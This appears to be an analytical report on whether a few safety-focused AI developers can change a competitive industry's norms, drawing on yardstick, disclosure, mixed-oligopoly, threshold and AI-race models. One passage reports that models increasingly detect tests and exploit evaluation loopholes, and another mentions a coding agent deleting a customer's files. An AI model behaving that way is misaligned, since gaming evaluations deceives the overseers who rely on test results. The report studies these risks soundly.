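# Can a Few Safety-Focused Developers Change the Norms of a Competitive AI Industry?

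## What it means for a few developers to change an industry's norms

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

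Safety-focused developers give safety as a main reason for their existence and accept some commercial cost for it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the best known of these developers, says that when one company adopts a responsible practice, its competitors feel pressure to match it, and the industry's norms shift. A norm here means a practice that companies follow because others do and because departing from it brings criticism or loss. Amodei's claim is part of the case for founding a safety-focused company, because if rivals do not follow, the company has mostly added one more fast competitor to the field.

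### The companies and their vocabulary

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scores models on an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Its 17 November ranking, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Fable scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) also compete, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new models from both in July. The best model from the strongest Chinese developers, the makers of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, trailed the leader by 12 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October.

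Two well-funded companies present safety as central to what they do. One is Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which is a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The other is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) that the company has one goal and one product, aims to advance safety and capability together, and had published no research in its first two years. Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that by late August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion and had not unveiled a product.

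A safety-focused developer is distinguished by how much it will give up for safety, which outsiders have to judge case by case. Endorsing safety in public does not set these two developers apart. In September 2026 six firms signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies at the meeting: Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

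Four terms come up often in this report. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards the company must use if a result is worrying. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Frameworks have since spread widely, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

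### The race to the top and the race to the bottom

Amodei calls his theory the race to the top. His fullest recent statement of it is the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract the best staff and so encourage competitors to match them, and that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight. He also describes how recruits carry the message to the companies they turned down. He concludes that a company run this way can lower the total risk from AI, including the risk from its competitors' models, below what it would have been had the company never existed.

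Amodei writes that the point of the race to the top is to prove by example that a company can work responsibly, and to use "market-like forces" to bring about the same conduct elsewhere. He distinguishes this from rushing to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Critics often target that second argument. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), for example, attacks AI leaders' excuse that they can race more safely than the competition. The two arguments need different evidence. A plan to get there first and be careful can work even if every rival stays reckless, but the race to the top fails in that case, however careful Anthropic is. Amodei lists nine safety decisions that he says hurt Anthropic commercially, which Constantin (2026) goes through in *I take responsibility*. The list is evidence of the company's sincerity, but it doesn't show whether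 other companies followed.

Amodei has given more than one account of how far the effect depends on being ahead. In an October reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the forces are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He put it more mildly in a footnote to the November essay, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. Constantin's paraphrase of the October post, that the strategy only works at the frontier, is stronger than anything Amodei wrote there. Calvin had also complained about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei conceded the company could have handled better.

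The differences in wording matter because a company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in believing that safety requires it to lead. Amodei does acknowledge that being ahead also accelerates the field, and he describes Anthropic's attempts to manage that tension as imperfect.

The opposite claim is that competition pulls careful companies down to the level of careless ones. Suppose a developer spends six extra weeks testing a model. Its customers cannot easily see the benefit of the extra testing, but they can see that a rival's model is already on sale. The developer loses business and the money it needs to train its next model, until it shortens the tests or falls behind the leading developers. This can happen even if nobody has bad intentions. Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a counterweight.

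Anthropic's critics think rivals are pulling its standards down. Calvin's list includes the third version of the RSP, which in his description gave up the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Neither item proves that rivals caused the change, and a company can speed up simply because it has more money and better tools. A company could also raise its rivals' standards on one practice while they lower its standards on another. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly hostile essay, holds that Anthropic is racing as fast as it can, but grants that it has probably improved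 some of its competitors' safety practices.

### Three meanings of "minority"

People who ask whether a safety-minded minority can change an industry may mean developers who are few in number, who have a small share of the market, or whose models are less capable than the leaders'. For most of Anthropic's history these conditions went together, so it was easy to miss that they are different.

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Forlini's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $17 billion, as Deutscher reported in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). That is more than 400 times its revenue for all of 2023, the year the first RSP appeared. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according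 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cautions that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that Anthropic is not a small player. Its position with the general public is weaker, and investors who spoke to Forlini saw OpenAI's consumer business as a possible advantage.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the November capability ranking, though GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on several individual tests, including one of agents doing scientific research. OpenAI or Google could take the lead with one strong release. Still, by December 2026 Anthropic is a minority only in that few companies are like it. Safe Superintelligence was a minority in other ways too, since it had no product when Globes wrote about it in August.

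This limits what some of the evidence can show. Much of the research on minorities and norms is about small outsiders, such as a few committed people in a larger group or a non-profit with a tiny market share. Those findings are relevant to Anthropic in 2023 and to anyone now thinking of founding a safety-focused developer, but much less relevant to a market leader. Conversely, if competitors copied Anthropic in 2026, they may have done so because it led the market, as firms in most industries copy their leaders, so a newcomer with the same ideals should not count on being copied too.

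If Amodei is right that influence grows with position, rivals should have responded faster, and on more burdensome practices, as Anthropic rose from a $41 million business to the top of the rankings. Faster responses alone would not confirm his view, because public worry about AI and government attention also grew over those years. But responses no faster in 2026 than in 2023 would count against it.

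### How influence could travel, and how to recognise it

A minority of developers could change the rest of an industry in at least four ways. First, customers, recruits or regulators can compare companies' conduct and reward or penalise each company for the difference, which economists call yardstick competition. Second, a public or non-profit competitor can offer a safer or fairer alternative, so that private firms must improve or lose users. When the state runs the supplier, this is usually called a public option. Third, open-source competition, which in AI mostly means open-weight models, can push closed companies to change their prices or release policies, though not always in the direction of safety. Fourth, voluntary disclosure by the best firms can lead others to disclose. Once the best firms publish their results, outsiders assume that firms that stay silent have something bad to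 hide, so all but the worst have to publish too, a prediction known as unravelling.

Amodei's theory draws mainly on comparison and disclosure. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, publishes no research and sells no product, so its rivals have very little to compare themselves with or copy.

The raw evidence for any of these routes is usually that a safety-focused developer did something and a rival later did something similar. Four checks help distinguish influence from coincidence.

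1. Did the rival act later?
2. Did it copy specific features?
3. Did the practice cost it something?
4. Can another cause explain the change?

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. In March, Alder announces that outside testers will receive each new model 21 days before release and may publish their findings without Alder's approval. In September, Birch announces an outside testing programme.

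That Birch acted six months after Alder is only weak evidence that Alder influenced it, because when a whole industry is moving in one direction, some companies will act later than others anyway. Birch may also have begun planning in January, before Alder announced anything, and the date Birch made its decision matters more than the date it published a press release.

The details of Birch's policy are better evidence of influence. A promise to work with outside experts could have come from anywhere, but if Birch gives testers the same 21 days and the same right to publish without approval, it is unlikely to have chosen those terms independently. However, a company that dislikes crediting a rival may reword what it borrows, so a lack of matching details doesn't rule out influence.

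Suppose that Birch's finished models already sat idle for a month while the sales staff prepared each launch. The 21 days then didn't delay Birch's launches. Birch may well have copied Alder, but the episode is not evidence that Alder's example can outweigh commercial pressure, as the race to the top requires. It would be evidence if Birch had held back a finished model for three weeks while a competitor launched.

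Finally, suppose that in August a state legislature passed a law requiring outside tests from the following January. Birch would have had to act anyway. One way to distinguish the two causes is to find a third company that falls under the law but does not compete with Alder for staff or customers. If it made the same change in the same month, the law is the better explanation. But Alder may have lobbied for the law. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's AI safety law, SB 53. When a safety-focused developer helps bring about a law, the law is one of the ways it influences its rivals, although that influence runs through legislators rather than the market-like forces Amodei describes in his essay.

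### Copying a document, copying a practice, reducing risk

Even if Birch clearly copied the policy, it may have copied only the document it posted on its website. It has copied the practice only if testers actually receive the model on day one, with enough access to examine it properly. The practice reduces risk only if the testers find a significant problem and Birch fixes it, or if the prospect of their finding one makes Birch more careful beforehand.

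A company can stop at any of these stages. The figure of 12 companies with new or updated frameworks in 2025 counts only documents. Even a faithfully copied practice may achieve little. According to the same report by Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer can run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability. Outsiders can read the documents and sometimes verify the practices, but they can rarely measure the risk.

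Amodei's claim, however, is about the total risk across the industry. A full test would weigh any safety improvements that Anthropic's example led to at other companies against the danger it added by accelerating the field, which he concedes is real. Nobody has measured either well, and the record of who copied what, and when, is evidence only about the safety improvements.

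## Economic models of comparison, disclosure and non-profit rivals

Economists modelled most of these routes long before anyone sold a language model. They were studying hospitals, water companies and operating systems, and none of their models is about safety. But the models specify exactly who has to notice what, and who has to pay for it, before a rival changes its behaviour.

### Yardstick competition

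If a regulator lets a town's only water company charge exactly what its water costs to supply, any saving lowers the price by the same amount, so the company has no reason to look for savings. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed tying each such monopoly's price to the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

Let c be the cost of supplying one unit and R(c) the amount a firm must spend to bring its unit cost down to c. Each further cut is dearer than the last. A firm that sells q units at price p and receives a lump sum T from the regulator earns

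(p − c)q + T − R(c).

In *Yardstick competition*, a study for the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) explain how Shleifer sets p and T. The regulator builds a "shadow firm" for each company out of all the other companies. The price p equals the shadow firm's average unit cost, and the lump sum T equals the average amount the others spent on cutting costs. Neither depends on the company's own figures, so it keeps all of any saving. Cutting c by one unit saves the company q, so it keeps cutting until the next cut would cost q, where −R′(c) = q. A planner minimizing the total cost of supplying the same q units, qc + R(c), would stop at the same point. Shleifer therefore concludes that each firm, acting in its own interest, cuts costs by the socially efficient amount.

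Suppose demand is fixed at 4 units, unit cost starts at 10, and lowering it to c requires spending R(c) = (10 − c)²/2. Total cost is lowest when −R′(c) = 10 − c equals demand, which happens at c = 6. The firm spends 8 to reach that unit cost, and the total cost of serving its customers, including this spending, falls from 40 to 32. At a unit cost of 7 or 5, the total would be 32.5. A firm whose regulator reimburses its own costs earns nothing extra by lowering them, so it stays at 10 if cutting costs takes any effort.

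This looks like a race to the top, but the pioneer gives its rivals no new reason to follow. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented companies from before, are joined by a third called Cedar, and all three start with costs of 10. Alder cuts to 6. Birch's price is now the average of 6 and 10, which is 8, and its lump sum is the average of 8 and 0, which is 4. If Birch stays at 10, it loses 4, and if it follows Alder to 6, it earns 4. Before Alder moved, Birch would have earned 0 by staying and 8 by cutting. Alder's move makes Birch poorer, but cutting improves Birch's position by 8 in either case, because the incentive comes from the payment rule.

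That makes Shleifer's model awkward to use in support of Amodei. The model requires a payer but not a pioneer, though a pioneer can still supply information, which the simple version leaves out. Canoy and colleagues point out that firms usually know which improvements are possible while the regulator doesn't, and that firms in one industry tend to know the same things. When one company's costs fall, the regulator learns that the others could probably have cut theirs too. In the same way, if Alder gives outside testers 21 days with each AI model and stays in business, Birch can no longer argue that no developer could afford to.

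### Does the yardstick fit AI safety?

Shleifer's real-world parallel was Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for elderly and disabled people. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) explains that since 1983 Medicare has paid hospitals a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost for that type of diagnosis, and hospitals keep what they save. The average Medicare patient's stay was a quarter shorter in 1985 than in 1980, and a survey that Tangerås cites found little direct evidence of worse care.

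Medicare could do this because hospitals resemble one another, it could count their admissions and costs, and it paid the hospitals. AI meets the first condition fairly well. Frontier developers train similar models by similar methods and compete for many of the same customers. They differ in some ways, such as whether they release model weights, but Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences that the regulator observes.

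Measurement is a much bigger obstacle. Canoy and colleagues require figures that would stand up in court, since a firm that loses money from the comparison may sue. An outsider can verify how many days testers had with a model, but a payer would really want to buy a lower probability of serious harm, which no existing test measures. Rewarding only what is easy to count can also backfire. Tangerås describes the fear that hospitals would meet cost targets by discharging patients too early, and he cites a finding by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that incentives should be weak when some of an agent's tasks are very hard to measure. On that reasoning, a huge prize for the best score on a safety benchmark would be a bad idea.

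Customers, recruits and investors may each favour the safer company, but none of them sets a developer's revenue by comparing it with its rivals. Canoy and colleagues consider a regulator of public agencies who can neither dismiss the managers nor tie salaries to results. Such a regulator can do little more than publish the comparison, which may still work if the organisations have standards and their staff want to meet them. The race to the top mostly depends on this weaker form of comparison. It may suit AI companies better than water companies, since many AI researchers care about safety. However, Canoy and colleagues warn that yardstick schemes can erode the motivation they rely on.

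Firms can also rig a comparison. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two firms that both know a cheap method of production is available. If both tell the regulator that it isn't, neither looks bad and both keep the savings. Such collusion is easier among a few similar firms, but similarity is also what makes the comparison usable. The equivalent in AI would be a tacit understanding that every developer describes its safety work in terms too vague to rank. An agreement to test for longer is different because the public gains from the coordination. Chong and Huet find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. A safety-focused developer is a natural candidate to do so first, and that would matter a good deal.

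Yardstick schemes also weaken a company's incentive to share improvements, which bears directly on Amodei's argument. Suppose Alder discovers a way to lower everybody's unit cost by 1 and publishes it. Its own cost and its shadow firm's cost both fall by 1, so Alder gains nothing. Canoy and colleagues therefore list lower investment in things that benefit the whole industry as one drawback of these schemes. Amodei's argument relies both on competitors copying Anthropic's techniques and on Anthropic standing out to recruits, but the more competitors copy, the less Anthropic stands out. A company that publishes anyway does so for its mission or for some reward outside the comparison.

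### Unravelling

The regulator in Shleifer's model can require firms to disclose their figures. Where no one has that power, firms might still disclose them voluntarily, and there is a theoretical argument that nearly all of them will.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to illustrate why sellers disclose quality. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, they infer that it is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the seller, expecting this, discloses everything.

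Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can detect any withholding, full disclosure is the only outcome in which the buyer always acts on what the reports imply.

With several firms, the argument works in steps. Five firms have qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If all five are silent, each receives the average, 3. Firm 5 can get 5 by publishing its quality, so it does. Buyers will then pay the silent firms only 2.5, the average of their qualities, so firm 4 publishes too. The average drops to 2 and firm 3 publishes, then to 1.5 and firm 2 publishes. Only firm 1 is still silent, so buyers can infer that its quality is 1.

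If publishing costs 0.6, firm 5 nets 4.4, still better than the 3 it would get by staying silent. Firm 4 nets 3.4 against 2.5, and firm 3 nets 2.4 against 2. Firm 2 would net 1.4 by publishing but gets 1.5 by staying silent, because buyers value it at the average of the two remaining firms. Firms 1 and 2 therefore stay silent, and buyers overrate firm 1 and underrate firm 2. A higher cost stops the process earlier. At 1.2 the three worst firms stay silent, and above 2 no firm publishes.

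Grossman proved his result for a monopolist, so unravelling, like the yardstick, doesn't strictly need a pioneer, only suspicious buyers. But the example with a cost of 0.6 has a second stable outcome. Suppose buyers already believe that only a firm of quality 1 would keep quiet. Firm 2 would then net 1.4 by publishing and 1 by staying silent, so it publishes, which confirms the buyers' belief. The same five firms with the same costs can therefore settle into a habit in which three of them publish or one in which four do, depending on how buyers already read silence, and this is about as close as disclosure theory comes to describing a norm. An early discloser that teaches the public to be suspicious can shift an industry from the first habit to the second.

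### Why firms stay silent anyway

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) conclude from their survey of the evidence that unravelling often does not happen, and that cost is only one of the reasons.

Many readers don't reason like Grossman's buyers. Suppose disclosure is free again, and half the readers take silence to mean average quality, 3, while the other half draw the correct inference. If firms 1 and 2 stay silent, the second group values them at 1.5, and the average valuation across all readers is 2.25. Firm 2 would get only 2 by publishing, so it stays silent. A moderate amount of naivety is therefore enough to stop the process, and the people who follow the AI industry closely, mostly specialists and some journalists, are a small part of the public that buys the product.

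A firm may also have nothing to disclose because it never ran a test. Suppose five firms have tested their products and know their qualities to be 1 to 5, while another five have the same spread of qualities but haven't tested. Publishing is free, and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a result or doesn't have one. The tested firms with qualities 1 and 2 gain by staying silent, because buyers value each silent firm at the group's average of (15 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.57. This may be the most damaging gap for AI, because a developer that skips a test for a dangerous capability looks the same from outside as one that ran the test and disliked the result. Outsiders can treat silence as bad news only once they know that the firm has a result, so a duty to run the test may matter more than a duty to publish it.

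Grossman's argument also depends on statements being verifiable. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is undefined. A developer's claim that "we take safety seriously" is unverifiable for the same reason. Where buyers cannot verify quality but can verify a breakdown, Grossman shows that a full warranty can substitute for disclosure, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less. Warranties help with ordinary AI failures, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's files. After a catastrophe, a developer's warranty could pay out no more than the developer's assets.

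Even a developer that publishes a great deal can choose which results most people notice. Milgrom considers the case where the salesman has N facts and the buyer can absorb only k of them. In the outcome he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer infers that each of the rest is no better than the worst one he has heard. A system card may run to hundreds of pages, but most people will take in only a few results, and a sceptical reader should assume that the ones in the launch announcement are the flattering ones.

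Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that firms can profit from withholding information about their products even when disclosure is free and everyone understands it. When products differ in several ways and customers want different things, high-quality firms as well as low-quality ones may prefer not to disclose.

One firm's disclosure may encourage or discourage another's. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several senders who inform the same receiver. Under some conditions, one sender's openness reduces the others' incentive to be open if disclosing is costly, but makes the others more open if hiding or falsifying information is costly. Suppose Alder publishes a detailed study of the dangers of a type of model that Birch also makes. If Birch would need months of staff time to produce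 its own study, it can rely on Alder's instead. If Birch is withholding a similar study and risks a leak or a subpoena, Alder's publication adds to the pressure to release it. A race to the top in disclosure is therefore more likely in an industry with whistleblowers and investigators, who make hiding information more costly.

An independent certifier can solve some of these problems. Dranove and Jin trace the idea to the 1890s, when American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee. The tests gave makers of good devices a way to stand out. Certification is most useful when buyers can't judge a product's quality even after using it, which is surely true of a frontier model's safety. But a certifier paid by the firms it judges has a conflict of interest.

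### A rival that does not maximise profit

Until the 1970s, according to Canoy and colleagues, "yardstick competition" meant that a state-owned firm competed with private ones and served as the benchmark. Economists now study that arrangement as a mixed oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, at least one of which pursues something other than profit. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) surveys the field, which now extends to environmental policy and public services.

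Suppose two firms sell the same product at a unit cost of 2, and the market price is 10 − Q, where Q is the total they supply. If both maximise profit, each supplies 2.67 units and the price is 4.67. If one firm instead commits to supplying a fixed amount s, whatever it earns, its rival maximises its profit by supplying (8 − s)/2.

| Committed firm supplies | Rival supplies | Price | Committed firm's profit | Rival's profit |
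|---|---|---|---|---|
| no commitment (2.67) | 2.67 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.50 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

A committed firm that supplies 3 units barely moves the price, while one that supplies 6 lowers it by more than a third. Size matters because the rival cuts its own output by half a unit for every extra unit the committed firm supplies, so a small public-spirited firm mostly replaces output that would have existed anyway.

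The profit column shows that a policy can look generous without being a sacrifice. At 3 or 4 units, the committed firm earns more than it would without the commitment, because the rival responds by producing less. A purely selfish firm that could commit first would choose 4. The firm earns less than it would without the commitment only beyond about 5.3 units.

In *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, De Fraja and Delbono (1989) ask what a firm should do if it cares about the welfare of everyone in the market. They compare four regimes. In the first three, the firm moves before its private rivals, moves at the same time as them, or maximises profit as they do. In the fourth, the state takes over the whole industry. Moving first is valuable, and in their working paper *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*, they show that the outcome is generally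 inefficient when the public firm cannot do so. Surprisingly, they also find that when there are enough private firms, the welfare-minded firm serves welfare best by maximising profit.

An example with rising costs makes this less strange. The price is still 10 − Q, but each additional unit costs a firm more than the last, so that at output q the next unit costs q. All firms choose their output at the same time, and a welfare-minded firm expands until its next unit costs as much as the market price. With one private rival, total welfare (the value to buyers minus the cost of production) is 32, compared with 31.25 if both firms maximise profit. With three private rivals, it is 38.78, slightly below the 38.89 reached if all four firms maximise profit. The rivals have already pushed the price down, so the welfare-minded firm's extra units add little for buyers, and it makes them at a higher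 cost than its rivals would.

The model covers prices and quantities but not harm from the product, so a safety-focused company would be reading too much into the result if it took it as permission to behave commercially in a crowded market.

The private firm in these models responds to losing market share, without ever adopting the other firm's values. When firms compete on quality and customers can choose between them, one firm's safety improvement may even discourage the other from matching it. Suppose Alder and Birch serve five customers each and earn a margin of 2 on every customer. Alder adds a safety feature that costs 1 per customer and raises its price by 1. Four of the ten customers value the feature at 3 and choose Alder. The other six don't care about it and choose Birch, which is cheaper. Birch has gained a customer without changing anything. If it copied the feature and the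 price increase, the firms would split the customers evenly again and Birch would be back to five. If instead six customers valued the feature and four didn't, Birch would be left with four, and copying Alder would raise its profit by bringing it back to five.

This kind of sorting lets a careful company survive on loyal customers while the rest of the industry carries on as before. It also removes the complaints that might have pushed Birch to improve, because the customers who would have complained have left. Much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on people who are not customers of either company, so even the careful customers may pay for less safety than the public needs.

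### Linux against Windows

Open-source software is an extreme case of a non-profit rival because its price is zero. Admirers of Linux, the free operating system, long argued that its many volunteers would find and fix faults faster than Microsoft could in Windows. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) built a model to examine that argument in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*.

A new group of users arrives in each period, and each user either buys Windows or downloads Linux. Both systems become more valuable as more people use them, since users report faults and outside programmers write software for popular systems. Linux improves faster with use, so each Linux user shifts the balance s times as much as a Windows user does, where s is greater than 1. The influence of past users fades over time. Windows starts with an advantage, and Microsoft takes future profits into account when it sets prices.

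If Microsoft took the largest profit available in each period, it would sell to half of the newcomers, and Linux would overtake it. A forward-looking Microsoft cuts its price to keep its user base large. The share of newcomers it must win depends on s. If s is 3 and the two systems are equally good when Windows has three times as many users as Linux, Windows needs more than three of every four newcomers to stay ahead. If s is 9, it needs more than nine in ten. But as long as Windows is ahead, Microsoft can attract as many newcomers as it likes by bringing the price close enough to zero, and Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat prove that Windows stays ahead however large s becomes. Datamation's *Study Windows Will Always Top Linux* pointed out that this result does not mean Windows is technically better.

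Linux, the free rival, also survives. Users who value an operating system most buy Windows, and those who value it least take Linux, because Microsoft never finds it worthwhile to cut its price to zero to win them. Linux keeps Windows cheaper and Microsoft's profit lower than they would be under monopoly. Society may still not gain, because outside programmers divide their efforts between two systems.

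Two conditions can overturn the result. First, if the influence of past users fades too quickly, Microsoft may be unable to hold its lead even by giving Windows away, and it leaves the market. Second, a fraction of newcomers, such as government offices, may use Linux whatever Windows costs. This matters only if they would otherwise have bought Windows, because Microsoft can then no longer win everyone. In the example where s is 3, Microsoft loses once the committed fraction exceeds a quarter. Where s is 9, the threshold is a tenth.

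If the model carries over to AI, a free or non-profit competitor could last for a long time and hold down prices without displacing the leader. But this depends on Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's assumption that the work volunteers and sponsors put into Linux is a given. An organisation that gives away frontier AI models must find another way to pay for each new one. Heavy fixed costs hurt the commercial side too. In the paper, a fixed cost of development makes Microsoft more likely to be forced out eventually. AI users may also be less attached to their supplier than operating system users are, which would make an early lead worth less.

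### A costly practice that buyers cannot see

Customers can't see most of the practices that matter for frontier safety. A company might, for example, spend heavily on monitoring how its most capable models behave on internal projects without its customers ever knowing.

In the earlier market, the price is 10 − Q and each firm's unit cost is 2. If Alder adopts a practice of this kind that raises its unit cost to 3, and buyers still see two identical products, Alder's sales fall from 2.67 units to 2 and its profit falls from 7.11 to 4. Birch's sales rise to 3 and its profit to 9, so the market shifts towards the less careful firm. If Birch then copied the practice, its profit would drop to 5.44, which gives it a clear incentive not to.

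Alder could respond by committing to supply 6 units regardless of profit. Birch would shrink to 1 unit, Alder would just break even, and Alder, the careful company, would supply six-sevenths of the market. That could be a real gain in safety. But Alder would have taken market share from Birch without changing Birch's conduct, and any investor who expected a return would object. Much of the case for a safety-focused developer that leads the market may rest on this kind of displacement rather than on changing the industry's norms.

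The Linux model is no more encouraging. In it, Microsoft can compete only on price, so it would respond to a competitor with an admirable hidden practice by cutting its price. The exception is when a group of large buyers who would otherwise have bought from the leader insist on the practice, but they would need a way to check that they were getting it.

Shleifer's scheme would reward the practice only if the payer could measure it. If the payer measured something else, such as scores on public safety tests, developers would have a reason to move money from internal monitoring to improving those scores. Unravelling also fails, because any company can make an unverifiable claim for free.

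Both of these predictions change once a trusted outsider can inspect the company and report what it finds. Payers can then reward the practice, and readers can notice when it is absent. But inspection has a cost. In the five-firm example, the most careful developers would accept it voluntarily, the least careful would not, and those in the middle would decide based on how the public had learned to interpret a refusal.

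## Models and experiments on tipping points and safety races

Whether a company looks bad for refusing inspectors depends partly on how many other companies have admitted them, so it may wait to see what the others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) built a simple mathematical model of this kind of waiting. His main example is a crowd on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person is better off joining.

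### Six companies and their thresholds

Suppose six frontier developers are considering a costly practice such as outside testing, and each has a threshold, the number of other companies that must adopt the practice before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Alder, with a threshold of 0, adopts first. Birch, which needs one adopter, follows, then Cedar, which needs two, and so on until all six have adopted. If Birch's threshold were 2 instead of 1, Alder would be the only adopter, because every other company would need at least two adopters first.

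The average threshold has barely moved, from 2.5 to 2.67. If the most reluctant company's threshold had instead risen to 6, which its five rivals can never meet, the average would also be 2.67, but five companies would adopt. The distribution of willingness matters more than the average, and in particular some company has to be willing to adopt after only one rival has. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome. An observer would probably call the original industry responsible and the changed one reckless, though five of the six companies are the same in both.

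On this account, a safety-focused developer should spend its effort on Birch first and leave the worst offender for later. A second unconditional adopter would also end the stall. If a seventh company with a threshold of 0 joins the industry, all seven adopt.

The outcome also depends heavily on chance. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will have at most one rioter. If six companies each draw a threshold at random from 0 to 5, all six adopt about 36% of the time, and at most one adopts about 47% of the time. One industry's history is therefore weak evidence about what a pioneer can generally achieve.

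Granovetter also lets people give some of their neighbours extra weight. In the stalled industry, Birch's threshold can be treated as two-fifths of the total weight of its five rivals. If Birch gives Alder three times the weight of each other rival, Alder alone makes up three-sevenths of that total, and Birch adopts. A market leader might get that extra weight where a small laboratory would not, which would fit Amodei's belief that influence grows with position.

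All of this requires that a practice become more attractive as more companies adopt it. That is plausible for publishing a safety framework, since the last company without one looks bad. It is much less plausible for delaying a release, because a careful developer can lose market share by waiting, as Bengio and colleagues note. With a practice like this, each new adopter can make the next company less willing to adopt it. If five companies hold back their models for a month, the sixth may gain more by releasing its own than it would have if the others had released too.

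### Races that reward the careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures the enmity between teams.

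If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance where

s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether, because each would then lose less by coming second.

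Armstrong and colleagues do not model a team that refuses to cut corners, but their equations can include one. The figures below again use μ = 1 and e = 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if all choose freely | If one team always chooses full safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 80% |

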